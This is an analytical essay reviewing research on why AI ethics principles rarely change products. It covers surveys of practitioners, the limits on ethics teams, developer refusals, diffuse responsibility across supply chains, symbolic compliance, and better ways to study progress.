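Practitioners who complain about abstract principles mostly want practical instructions. For *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six. Only 13% of the survey respondents had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. For codes of conduct, which are less specific, the figures were about 20% and 24%. These percentages represent only a handful of people, but the interviewees similarly complained that the number of frameworks confused them and that principles gave them little clarity.

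More guidance has appeared since then, but it has not solved the problem. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. The executives' companies still struggled to use guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the advice was not tied to particular stages of development.

General guidance also has to cover very different products. A bank that wants to lend fairly has to follow discrimination law and may not be allowed to collect data on its customers' ethnicity. A music service has a different problem, because if it recommends songs that are already popular, more people play them, and the program then recommends them even more often. Both companies can promise to be fair, but the music service would learn very little about which musicians it is ignoring from a test designed for loans.

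Even a suitable test is useless if nobody can interpret the results. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues summarise, data scientists trusted software-generated charts of a model's decisions that they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. Engineers also often have no training in explaining fairness tests to managers, while lawyers and ethicists struggle to turn policies into instructions engineers can follow.

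Generative AI, which produces text or images, has made principles harder to apply. A tester can check a credit model by comparing approval rates across groups, but a chatbot can give an almost unlimited number of answers, and it is often unclear which groups those answers affect. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that designers and policy staff considered these models more opaque than earlier ones.

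Clearer rules and better training should therefore help, but the experience of companies' ethics teams suggests that they are not enough.

### How ethics teams work

An ethics team typically has experts and a mandate from the company but no product of its own, so its staff have to persuade other teams to change theirs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews about this work with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The paper calls these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to build support for a new practice without the authority to require it.

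Ethics workers begin by finding out which teams are building something risky and who has influence there. One used to consult a team's manager and an engineer who knew the team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another described the diplomacy of asking engineers for help without taking up too much of their time. A third rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help the team make a better product.

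Most product teams were friendly, and some of their members were deeply interested. But the ethics staff spent more time with willing teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so whether anyone dealt with a problem could depend on personalities rather than on how risky the product was.

Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles that made persuasion difficult even when people were sympathetic:

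- **Launch dates.** Product managers control a team's time and budget, and they resisted recommendations that might delay a release. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive.
- **Targets.** Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that it would lose more money by leaving a feature unrestricted than by restricting it. He never saw evidence strong enough to do so.
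- **Reorganisations.** The same intern had three bosses in three months. Each change can break the relationships that ethics staff rely on and leave nobody who remembers what a team has already tried.

The researchers also spoke to a director outside the ethics team who oversaw much automation. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely arose because the company was "well-managed". Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. His answer suggests that a manager who isn't hostile to an ethics team can still ignore it because he believes it has nothing to do.

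Ethics staff took personal risks when they pressed their concerns. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Staff from marginalised groups often felt a stronger duty to speak up, and several participants thought they faced greater risks for doing so. Of the more than 150 people invited to take part in the study, many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore have missed the people with the worst experiences.

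### What ethics teams achieve

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) examined what AI ethics work achieves once a company has had time to organise it. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who did this work at eight US technology companies. Some belonged to established teams, and others were their company's first full-time ethics staff.

The more established teams had changed how their companies worked. At one company, ethics review was voluntary at first, and staff had to chase product teams to take part. With support from senior leaders, it later became compulsory before release, alongside privacy and security checks. Other teams had built shared filters for harmful content so that each product team did not have to make its own.

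Some teams also added fairness measures to the software their companies use for A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Engineers could then see how a change affected fairness as well as sales. But one participant who described such a measure said that "having people take action on it is another" matter.

Ethics staff had much more control over finding problems than over fixing them. One scientist, brought in to help with a major launch, was told there were three months left and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In another case, ethics staff wanted to block certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product because people might misuse it. The product team considered the feature too exciting to lose, so it kept the feature and accepted stricter limits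 elsewhere.

Late fixes were often superficial. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Collecting better training data might have dealt with the cause, but that takes much longer.

Participants said three arguments persuaded product teams: that the law required a change, that the change would improve the product, and that the company was already facing a scandal. Legal arguments worked best. One participant said a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement among executives.

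These arguments are less useful for harms that are legal, affect few users and have not been in the news. A participant who worked on fairness said that if an improvement had no legal benefit and a large downside for the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Another participant worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team moved to legal compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

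Many participants thought their job was to provide good information and that product managers should weigh it against cost and usefulness. That is reasonable, since a company could also harm people by withholding a useful product. But the manager making the decision usually has a launch date to meet, and the people who might suffer from a mistake seldom take part. A rule that lets ethics staff delay a launch until a senior executive has heard both sides would give them some power without letting them make the final decision.

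Both studies rely on ethics staff describing their own work and their colleagues' motives. Many participants in the later study admitted they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. The company may have had good reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations they thought it had ignored.

Jobs on responsible AI teams were insecure. Companies laid off several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, some before the study began and others afterwards. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue part of the work as a volunteer. The studies from 2024 and 2025 that Deng and colleagues reviewed report more specialised jobs in responsible AI, but still far fewer staff than in product development. Staff linked the shortage to burnout. Microsoft still had a central office for responsible AI in 2026, but one very large company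 is weak evidence of what has happened to these teams elsewhere.

### What developers object to

Developers who raise concerns outside an ethics team usually have even less support. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns with software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The participants were software engineers in general, though most interviewees built "smart" machines of some kind. Participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are.

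Participants described their concerns without a list of principles to choose from. The most common were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Many of these people objected to the software's purpose, which a fairness test or a model card would not have changed. Widder and colleagues arranged the concerns by how much of the organisation's business each one called into question.

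| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in simulations of construction cranes | The company welcomed the warning and investigated |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that could deny people insurance | The client rejected the engineer's solution |
| A whole product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | No change to the design could remove the objection |
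| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought that raising it would mean asking the founders to close the company |

Neither vague principles nor missing skills can explain the insurance case. The engineer knew that the rounding could wrongly exclude homes near the edge of a flood zone, and he had been flooded himself. He suggested that the software return a third answer for borderline homes, so staff would check further. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, so he resigned.

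Some developers changed a product by giving managers a practical reason instead of their ethical one. A researcher feared that a facial identification system, which works out who is in a picture, would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team had too few people to build it, and persuaded them to develop a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. The managers learned nothing about the ethical problem, and could return to the original plan after hiring more staff.

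Others refused, including an engineer working on hospital software who told a manager he would rather be disciplined or fired than put patients at risk by rushing out an update. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Some engineers moved to another project, which is easier for senior staff and in companies with plenty of other work. One company let anyone decline military projects. A few engineers pretended to do the work or deliberately did it badly, which is harder to defend because other people may rely on the software, believing it is sound.

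### What refusal costs

Resigning from a project does not necessarily stop it. One person who turned down a contract found that the company hired someone else, but a contractor heard that a client had cancelled a project after he left. Resigning probably has more effect when the developer is hard to replace and the client is already uncertain.

Raising a concern or quitting is also much riskier for some people than for others. One participant could afford to leave because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Parents and people with medical conditions are less free to give up a salary. Immigrants on an employer-sponsored visa may have to find another job quickly or leave the country. After another participant raised a concern, a director told him that his career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

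Several participants described anxiety or depression. The engineer in the insurance case became so distressed by what employers asked him to do that he once vomited in the car park before work. A pleasant workplace did not always help, because some found it harder to challenge a boss they liked.

In the survey by Morley and colleagues, half of the respondents said they would leave their job if a product's ethical implications made them uncomfortable, though resigning is harder than saying so in a questionnaire. Fewer than two thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, so some might have to consider resigning before they had found anyone to talk to. Widder and colleagues argue that training developers to notice problems is not enough if they have no power to resolve them. They suggest that developers may have more influence when they act together, although only two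 of their participants mentioned unions.

### Building on another company's model

Practitioners have even less power over a product when another company made part of it. For example, an AI laboratory might train a general language model, a software company might use it to score job applications, and an employer might decide what score an applicant needs to get an interview. The laboratory can say that it does not control how customers use the model. The software company can say that it did not train the model and does not choose whom to hire. The employer can say that it bought a tested product from experts.

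In their 2023 interviews with engineers, summarised in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus found that people in an AI supply chain take responsibility only for the components they directly control. That is a sensible way to organise engineering, but it can leave nobody responsible for how the components work together.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The software company tests its tool on 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, using a cut-off score that half of group A reaches. The tool selects 500 people from group A and 421 from group B, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.84, above the company's minimum of 0.80. The employer has few vacancies, so it raises the cut-off until only 100 people from group A reach it. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, only about 69 people from group B reach it. The ratio is now 0.69,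 which is below the company's minimum.

The model and the applicants are the same in both cases. Group B's average score is only slightly lower, but a small difference in averages has a larger relative effect among the highest scorers. The software company reported its test accurately, and the employer made an ordinary business decision. Neither would notice the problem unless the employer repeated the test or told the software company which cut-off it used.

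*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company may not know about risks in an AI system it has bought. The supplier may know about a risk but keep it confidential, the supplier may not realise it has created one, or the risk may appear only when different technologies are combined. The hiring tool is an example of the third, since its risk depends on both the scores and the cut-off.

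Deng and colleagues explain that companies developing general models may have no access to data about the people who use the final products, while companies building those products may know little about how the underlying model was designed. A company that wants to test for bias may need sensitive data that only its customer holds. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see what others in the supply chain have done.

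When something goes wrong, poor records make it hard to establish who could have prevented it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each organisation can plausibly blame another. Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) were committed to preventing harm but were already leaving the main responsibility to their users. *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that responsibility can also be diluted between teams and levels of management within a single organisation.

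One remedy, proposed in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, is to divide responsibility according to what each company knows, controls and can prevent. The company using the system would remain primarily responsible. For the hiring tool, the software company could publish results for several cut-offs, and the employer could check its own selection rates and report problems back. This would cost little compared with a discrimination case. But Deng and colleagues found relatively few studies of supply chains, so there is more evidence that companies divide responsibility than that any particular arrangement solves the resulting problems.

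### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Organisational researchers call keeping a formal policy separate from daily work "decoupling". Ali and colleagues describe two forms. In one, people ignore the policy, and in the other they follow it but it has little effect on the outcome it is supposed to improve.

In the simpler form, the company would promise to test the hiring tool for bias and never do it. In the subtler form, it would test the tool every month, find the same problem each time, and produce a report that nobody acts on. Everyone would have done the job the policy gave them, and an auditor would find all the reports, but the applicants would be no better off. Ethics staff who can measure a problem but cannot get a product team to fix it are in much the same position.

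A company may decouple policy from practice without intending to deceive anyone. Outsiders ask it to be fair, investors want new products quickly, and it creates a separate department for each demand. Ali and colleagues draw on work by Bromley and Powell, who also describe means-ends decoupling, in which a company carries out a policy that may not achieve its goal. They expect this form to be more common where results are hard to measure. Fairness is hard to measure because nobody can easily count the people whom a better system would have treated differently.

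Certificates can also create a false impression of compliance. The startup studied by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate confirms that an organisation has procedures for governing AI, but the EU's AI Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must record. The startup's developers still had to work out those requirements themselves. Its managers recognised the difference, but a customer might assume that a certified company's systems meet the Act's requirements.

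Decoupling becomes symbolic compliance when the policies, forms or committees are used to satisfy a rule. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened in American employment law. As Ahlawat et al. and Deng et al. describe her work, the law banned discrimination without specifying exactly what employers had to do. Employers responded by expanding personnel departments and introducing formal procedures. Courts then began to treat these procedures as evidence of compliance, even where an employer's underlying practices had not changed.

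Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to decide what the law means. An equal opportunities policy and a complaints office make an employer look more responsible. If a court counts the policy in the employer's favour without asking whether anyone uses it, other employers have a reason to copy the policy and do nothing more.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data, including the company's "legitimate interests". The law describes this ground only loosely, so company lawyers and consultants are the first to decide what it covers. According to Waldman, judges may begin by mentioning a company's privacy procedures, then treat them as relevant to whether it complied, and eventually accept them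 as compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues also cite his argument that companies restrict their privacy staff so much that the staff's work ends up serving the companies' interest in collecting data.

The same could happen with AI. The AI Act lets companies choose their own measure of bias, so a company could pick the one that makes its product look best, document the test thoroughly and give the file to a regulator. Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening in responsible AI. They recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. For the hiring tool, a regulator would ask what the company changed after measuring a ratio of 0.69, as well as whether it had kept a record.

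Symbolic compliance is a more precise charge than "ethics washing", the accusation that companies use ethics mainly for publicity. It does not depend on anyone's motives, since sincere employees can run a procedure that achieves nothing. It also allows that some procedures work. Ethics staff used the law to get changes that product teams would otherwise have refused, so a legal requirement can strengthen their position even if the company first adopted its procedures for show. The risk is that ethics staff may then have little time for problems the law doesn't mention.

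### Is there a gap at all?

After fieldwork with three AI startups, Ruster and Davis dispute the assumption behind all these explanations, that a company starts with a principle and then fails to carry it out. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, they argue that principles and practices are "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving" (quoted in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos). On this view, developers find out what fairness requires by dealing with real data, users and technical limits, rather than starting with a finished idea of it.

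Do-Ngoc and Carmel make a related argument in their study of systems for detecting human trafficking. They chose this field partly because people in it share an ethical purpose, so commercial pressure, the obvious explanation in ordinary technology companies, cannot account for their disagreements as easily. They trace an ethical concern through four stages, which they call perception, judgement, situated action and socio-technical materialisation.

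Suppose a team wants its software to treat a phone number that appears in several escort advertisements as a sign of trafficking. Perception means noticing that sex workers who are not victims may also share a phone. Judgement means deciding how much a false accusation matters compared with a missed victim. Situated action is what the team can do, given its data, time and authority. Materialisation is what ends up in the software or the rules for using it. The team might require a second sign before the software alerts the police, add a warning to the manual, or change nothing.

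A concern can disappear at any stage. An engineer who sees the phone number as a purely technical feature never considers false accusations. A support worker may notice the problem immediately but have no say in the design. Earlier and later stages can also affect each other. After a month of alerts, for example, the team may notice a group of people it had not considered and change its mind about what counts as responsible.

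Unlike the idea of a gap, this account explains the earlier hiring example, in which a model passed its check for ethnicity but still disadvantaged women in one group. The team had followed its rule correctly, but it needed a better understanding of fairness, which it could hardly have gained before seeing the results.

However, the evidence is limited. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recruited 11 of their 14 participants through professional connections or referrals from other participants. Some participants worked for commercial organisations, so the field is not free of commercial pressure. People who share a commitment to stopping trafficking may also still lack the money or authority to act on a concern.

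The argument that a principle's meaning always develops in practice could also give companies an excuse to redefine fairness whenever a product fails a test. Teams therefore need to record the old definition, the new one and the reason for the change, so that outsiders can judge whether the team learned something or merely lowered the standard. The word "gap" also fits some cases, such as the insurance case, where the engineer understood the harm and had a solution but the people with authority refused it.

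### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would help.

| Explanation | What should help if it is right | Why it is not the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Principles are too abstract | Specific requirements for each kind of product | Product teams did not always act on precise fairness measures |
| Developers lack skills | Training, and experts who work with the team | The engineer in the insurance case had a workable solution |
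| Companies put profit and speed first | Legal penalties, customer demand, or targets that include ethics | People who share an ethical purpose still disagree about what to build |
| Ethics staff and developers lack authority | The power to delay a launch or appeal to senior leaders | Someone with authority can still overlook a problem |
| Suppliers divide responsibility | Shared test results and clear duties for each company | Teams within one company also leave problems to each other |
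| Meaning develops during the work | Early involvement of affected people, and regular review of the rules | Managers sometimes reject a concern that everyone understands |

Most of these explanations are compatible, because a single project can run into several obstacles in turn. A team may first need a definition of fairness, then someone who can test for it, then permission to delay the launch, and finally data from a supplier. Removing one obstacle may only reveal the next, so it is risky to judge a remedy by itself. A training course that developers badly needed might have no visible effect because they still had no authority.

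Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account suggests that two teams with the same rule, data, budget and power would still build different systems if one came from policing and the other from victim support. Someone who thinks commercial pressure and weak authority almost fully explain why principles fail to change products would expect the systems to be similar. Researchers could test this by giving both teams the same task and comparing which warning signs they chose and how they handled false alarms.

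Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. Companies could learn a good deal about why without running an experiment if they required product teams to give a reason each time. The most common reason might be that the team found the advice unclear, lacked the skills, had no time, needed a supplier's help or disagreed. Depending on the reason, the company could rewrite the guidance, train its developers, move the launch date, renegotiate a contract or give the ethics team more power.

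## Has practice improved, and can practitioners' own accounts show it?

Practice has probably improved since 2019, at least in the companies that researchers have studied. Practitioners talk about fairness and transparency more readily, more of them have jobs devoted to these issues, and some teams now test for bias routinely. But nearly all the evidence comes from what practitioners tell researchers, and it is much weaker evidence that the products have become fairer.

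### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 is the fullest account of the trend. Most (106) used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

Interviews dominate partly because of how the researchers chose the studies. They excluded case studies without human participants, so an analysis of a company's documents or products would not have qualified. The review is therefore a good guide to what practitioners say, but it is poorly suited to checking whether their accounts are accurate.

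Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. All nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, and they started from 45 papers they already knew. So they know the field well, but also have an interest in showing it has achieved something. They don't seem to have flattered the industry, though, since they report how often companies give responsible AI a low priority.

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in more recent studies usually recognise these concepts and can say why they matter, even when their jobs have little to do with them.

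Specialist jobs have appeared too, including responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness. Others found biases "by happenstance" or discussed them in "water cooler conversations". Since 2023, more participants have described established procedures, and one study found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their employer supported it. Some companies also keep internal databases of failures reported by users, which help teams see how a system behaves after release.

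These changes are plausible, but the review can't show how common they are. Deng and colleagues give approximate counts of the studies that mention three of the four main obstacles, but not of those that mention improvements. They cite seven studies to show that fairness testing has become more established, but don't say how many of the 107 studies published since the start of 2023 found teams that still do no fairness testing.

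The people in the studies also changed. One of the seven describes practitioners who specialise in AI fairness, who could be expected to test for it. Researchers in early studies often showed participants a new tool and asked for their opinion, while later researchers could look for people who already used such tools. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from interviewing different people. The new specialist jobs are a real change, but they don't show that ordinary developers behave differently.

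### Repeat studies

Interviewing the same people twice avoids this problem. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) drew on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 people took part in both rounds. They thought people had begun to treat AI ethics as more important, regardless of how much experience they themselves had in responsible AI work.

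This is better evidence of a change in attitudes than interviewing different people each time. But the developers were also three years older, and some had presumably moved into jobs where ethical questions came up more often. If each interview in 2020 was with a different person, 29 of the original 55 did not return. Anyone who had left AI because their employer ignored their concerns could easily be among those 29. A developer can also correctly notice that colleagues talk about ethics more but not know whether they build anything differently.

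*Technical challenges and perception* (Oldfield, 2023) repeated a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, three of whom later worked on the review. Oldfield used the same questions but could not reach the same people. The original survey had 267 respondents, many from very large companies. Oldfield advertised hers to more than 2,000 people and received 21 responses, half of them from companies with fewer than 250 employees. She did not run statistical tests.

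| Question | Change since the 2019 survey |
|---|---|
| Does the team prioritise fairness? | More said yes |
| Does it have some control over data collection? | More said yes |
| Does it consider fairness when collecting data? | Fewer said yes |
| Does it use key metrics to monitor fairness? | About the same, at roughly 30% |
| Has it ever found a fairness problem? | More said yes |

Even the direction of these changes is uncertain. In the later survey, 45% said they prioritised fairness, which probably means 9 out of 20 answers. The 95% interval for that share is about 26% to 66%, and it doesn't account for differences between the two samples, which one result suggests were large. In 2019, 71% of those who answered a question about tools for predicting the side effects of a fairness fix said such tools would be very useful, compared with about 11% in the later survey. Developers are unlikely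 to have solved that problem in a few years, so the drop probably reflects differences between the samples.

The last row of the table is also ambiguous. Oldfield took the rise in reported problems as a sign that little had improved, but it could also mean that teams had started testing and found problems they previously missed. The number of problems found is informative only if we also know how many tests the teams ran.

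Deng and colleagues cite this survey as evidence of progress, quoting Oldfield's suggestion of a "general move within the practitioner community". Oldfield was less optimistic. She added that companies mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and her 2023 summary of the work for LSE is titled *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening*. She has a stake in that conclusion, since she has created software and accreditation schemes meant to help close the gap. Her respondents' motives were more mixed than she suggests. About 68% wanted to avoid breaking the law and 58% to avoid a public relations disaster, but 60% cited ethical responsibility and 95% wanted a better product.

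A more reliable comparison would need many more people. Researchers would need about 390 randomly chosen practitioners in each round to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55%.

### How practitioners' accounts can mislead

Developers asked how often they consider fairness know which answer sounds better, and they are probably more tempted to give it as awareness spreads. A developer who could easily admit in 2019 to never having thought about fairness would be embarrassed to say so in 2024, after the company's compulsory training course. Some of the reported improvement may therefore reflect a change in what people are willing to admit.

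Volunteers are another source of error, because they tend to care about the subject already. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) partly avoided this through research inside a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. The researchers sat in on governance and project meetings, talked informally with two developers, and interviewed two enthusiasts from the governance team and three data scientists. Their observations totalled about 22 hours.

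The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but they found that the more urgent problem was that many practitioners felt disconnected from the process or resisted it. A study that had recruited only enthusiasts might have concluded that the organisation needed a better template. This was a single organisation, but it shows how much the choice of participants can affect what a study concludes.

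Paying participants attracts some people who would not volunteer out of interest in the subject, but it also gives people a reason to claim they are qualified. Baldwin and colleagues paid their Prolific participants an average of $12.58 an hour. They considered testing applicants with programming questions, but chatbots can answer those accurately. Of the 450 people they recruited on Prolific, 120 did not finish the survey.

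Kallina, Bohné and Singh had similar difficulties in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). They could not select AI practitioners directly, so they looked for people with skills such as coding and interface design, and ended the survey for anyone who reported too little AI experience. Of their 149 participants, they excluded 17 who did not finish and two who took less than four minutes, compared with a median of 22. They also interviewed only ten people, all recruited from the survey. Anyone who had misrepresented their job could in principle have been interviewed too, though an interview would be much harder to fake.

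Other people avoid taking part because they fear how their employers will react. Some practitioners told Oldfield that their company might disapprove of their participation because their answers could make it look bad. Many of them later answered similar questions in a more general survey about perceptions of AI. They had reason to be careful, since Ali and colleagues found that staff take considerable personal risks when they raise ethical issues. If people at the worst companies are the most afraid, surveys will make the industry look better than it is. But people with a grievance may be especially keen to talk, so surveys could also make it look worse.

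Researchers can protect participants by hiding who they are, but this makes their accounts harder to check. Do-Ngoc and Carmel described employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms because the anti-trafficking field is so small. This was sensible, but readers cannot compare what participants said with the systems they helped build.

Even honest and careful participants may not mean the same thing by "ethics". In Widder's interviews, it was far from settled which kinds of work count as legitimate AI ethics. One of Oldfield's respondents wrote that their company's credit scoring was "fundamentally about fairness". The respondent may have meant that an accurate score treats each borrower fairly. A campaigner might call the same score unfair if it leads the bank to reject one ethnic group more often, yet both could truthfully say they prioritise fairness.

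People can also understate what they do. A developer who collects more photographs of dark-skinned faces because the model performs badly on them may consider this quality control and tell an interviewer that ethics never comes up. Asking about specific actions reduces this problem, because "When did you last compare error rates between groups?" is easier to answer accurately than "How often do you consider fairness?"

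### Structures and practices in 1,000 companies

Companies look worse when researchers ask separately about their structures and safeguards than when researchers ask whether they take ethics seriously. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies in February and March 2024. Each company had annual revenue of at least about $500 million, and the executives knew something about its decisions on responsible AI.

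The researchers gave each company two scores out of 100. The organisational score measured structures such as governance, risk management, training and support from leaders. The operational score measured how many safeguards, such as reducing bias or testing resistance to attacks, the company had fully put into practice against the risks it considered relevant. A score above 87.5 placed a company in the top of five levels.

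About 9% of companies reached the top level for structures, compared with 0.8% for practice. Most companies had fairly well-developed structures, but the average operational score was only about 35, and 7% of companies scored zero. Just over 45% of the executives reported an AI ethics board or equivalent. Reuel and colleagues warn that such companies may look better prepared than they are, which could give customers and regulators a false sense of security.

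However, the scoring exaggerates the gap, because companies received partial credit for unfinished structures but none for unfinished safeguards. A company with every structure and every safeguard half finished would score 50 for structures and 0 for practice.

The operational score can also penalise companies for being thorough. Executives answered questions only about safeguards against risks they had identified. A company that identifies two risks and deals fully with both would score 100, while one that identifies ten and deals fully with five might score about 50. In the survey, companies that identified more risks tended to score lower. These companies may have had harder problems or looked more carefully.

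No company reached the top level for both structures and practice, but this does not show that the two exclude each other. Only eight companies reached the top level for practice, and even if the scores were unrelated, fewer than one of them would be expected to reach the top level for structures as well.

The survey also relies on self-report, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have wanted to look good. The survey was anonymous and included indirect questions to reduce this, but an executive may still sincerely believe that a safeguard is in use when the developers have abandoned it. Several of the researchers work for Accenture, a consulting firm that advises companies on responsible AI and so benefits if companies think they have more to do. Still, executives reported few finished safeguards even though they had reason to present their companies well.

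Outsiders can check research more easily than products. Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 22 researchers, who could only describe their habits, but Nishi and colleagues could compare flagged papers with later versions of the same work. There is usually no such public record for a company's hiring software. To find out whether the company acted on a failed fairness test, an outsider would need the test results, later versions of the model and permission to examine both.

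### Who is missing from the evidence

Most of the studies in the review concern older forms of machine learning that sort or predict, such as credit models. Only a few, published mainly in 2025, focus on generative AI. Some findings probably carry over, such as those about unrealistic deadlines, which chatbot teams can also face. Findings about fairness tests and documentation may not, because models that give open-ended answers and change quickly are harder to test and document.

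Researchers have also paid little attention to the companies that build the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues suggest studying OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because their fast pace and high stakes may create problems that older technology companies don't have. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide some outside evidence, but they focus more on the models' dangers than on how staff settle everyday ethical questions.

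The geographical gaps are just as large. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 130 included people from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine from Asia. The exact American figure is unclear, because elsewhere in the review they give the American share as 38%. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 201 of the 411 people who gave their location were in North America and 16 were in Asia.

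With so few studies, differences between countries are easy to misread. In a 2023 comparison by Di, which Deng and colleagues summarise, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI. But reducing poverty is also an ethical aim, so the two groups may have disagreed about which inequalities matter most and how technology affects them.

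The executives surveyed by Reuel and colleagues give a different impression of Asia. Companies there and in North America had the highest organisational scores, and those in Singapore and Japan scored especially well. This doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews, because the studies covered different countries and jobs, and a company can have an impressive policy that its engineers find irrelevant. But the difference shows that generalising about a continent from nine studies is risky.

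Researchers have also mostly interviewed engineers, designers and responsible AI staff, and much less often the lawyers, product managers and purchasing staff who help shape a product. As a result, much of what is known about why managers reject ethical advice comes from the people who gave it.

### Studies that would tell more

Each of the main improvements that practitioners report could be checked against something other than their own accounts.

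| Reported improvement | Evidence that could check it |
|---|---|
| Greater awareness | How many developers notice a hidden ethical problem in a realistic task |
| More specialist jobs | Staff numbers over several years, including redundancies |
| Routine fairness testing | Test logs, matched with the dates of releases |
| Better documentation | A random sample of documents, compared with the systems they describe |

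Test logs would be especially useful alongside interviews. Suppose researchers spend a year following a team that makes hiring software, and its manager says the team tests every release for bias. The log shows that the team tested 10 of its 12 releases beforehand. Four of the 10 fell below the company's minimum ratio of selection rates. The team changed the model in one of these cases and approved the other three releases as exceptions.

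The manager's statement was nearly true, but it would have been misleading about what the tests achieved. Without the log, the researchers might not have known to ask about the three exceptions. The log could not show why they happened. The team may have had too few applicants for a reliable result, or a customer may have been waiting.

Researchers have already combined these methods to study other aspects of software work. *Evolving with AI* (2026) examines the effects of AI coding tools. It combines logs of developers' activity over time with a survey about how they thought their work had changed, followed by interviews with five respondents about why they had answered as they did. A study of ethical decisions would be harder, because software records when a developer edits a file but not when a colleague persuades a manager to drop a harmful feature. Developers who know that researchers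 will read the logs may also run tests mainly so that the tests are recorded.

To avoid relying on volunteers, researchers could choose teams at random from a list of all the teams in a company and return to them every six months. They would also need to follow people who changed jobs, since those who leave may have the most to say about why a procedure failed. Deng and colleagues also recommend longer fieldwork and suggest placing researchers inside companies. An embedded researcher sees much more than a visitor but may become reluctant to criticise colleagues.

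Survey researchers can use a coin toss to ask questions that people are afraid to answer. Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer yes, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they have ever written an ethics statement they knew to be false. Nobody can tell whether an individual yes is an admission or the result of the toss. If 130 of 200 people say yes, about 100 of them do so because they got heads, so about 30 of the other 100 people have admitted to a false statement. The estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%. This is less precise than a direct question would be if everyone answered it honestly, but people have less reason to lie.

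The main obstacle to most of these studies is access, because companies control the logs and can choose which researchers see them. The companies with the least to hide are the most likely to agree. Researchers could reduce this problem by getting written permission to publish before they start. Under that agreement, the company could remove trade secrets and personal data, but not unfavourable results. Regulators could also require companies to give independent researchers access, so that companies with poor records could not decline.
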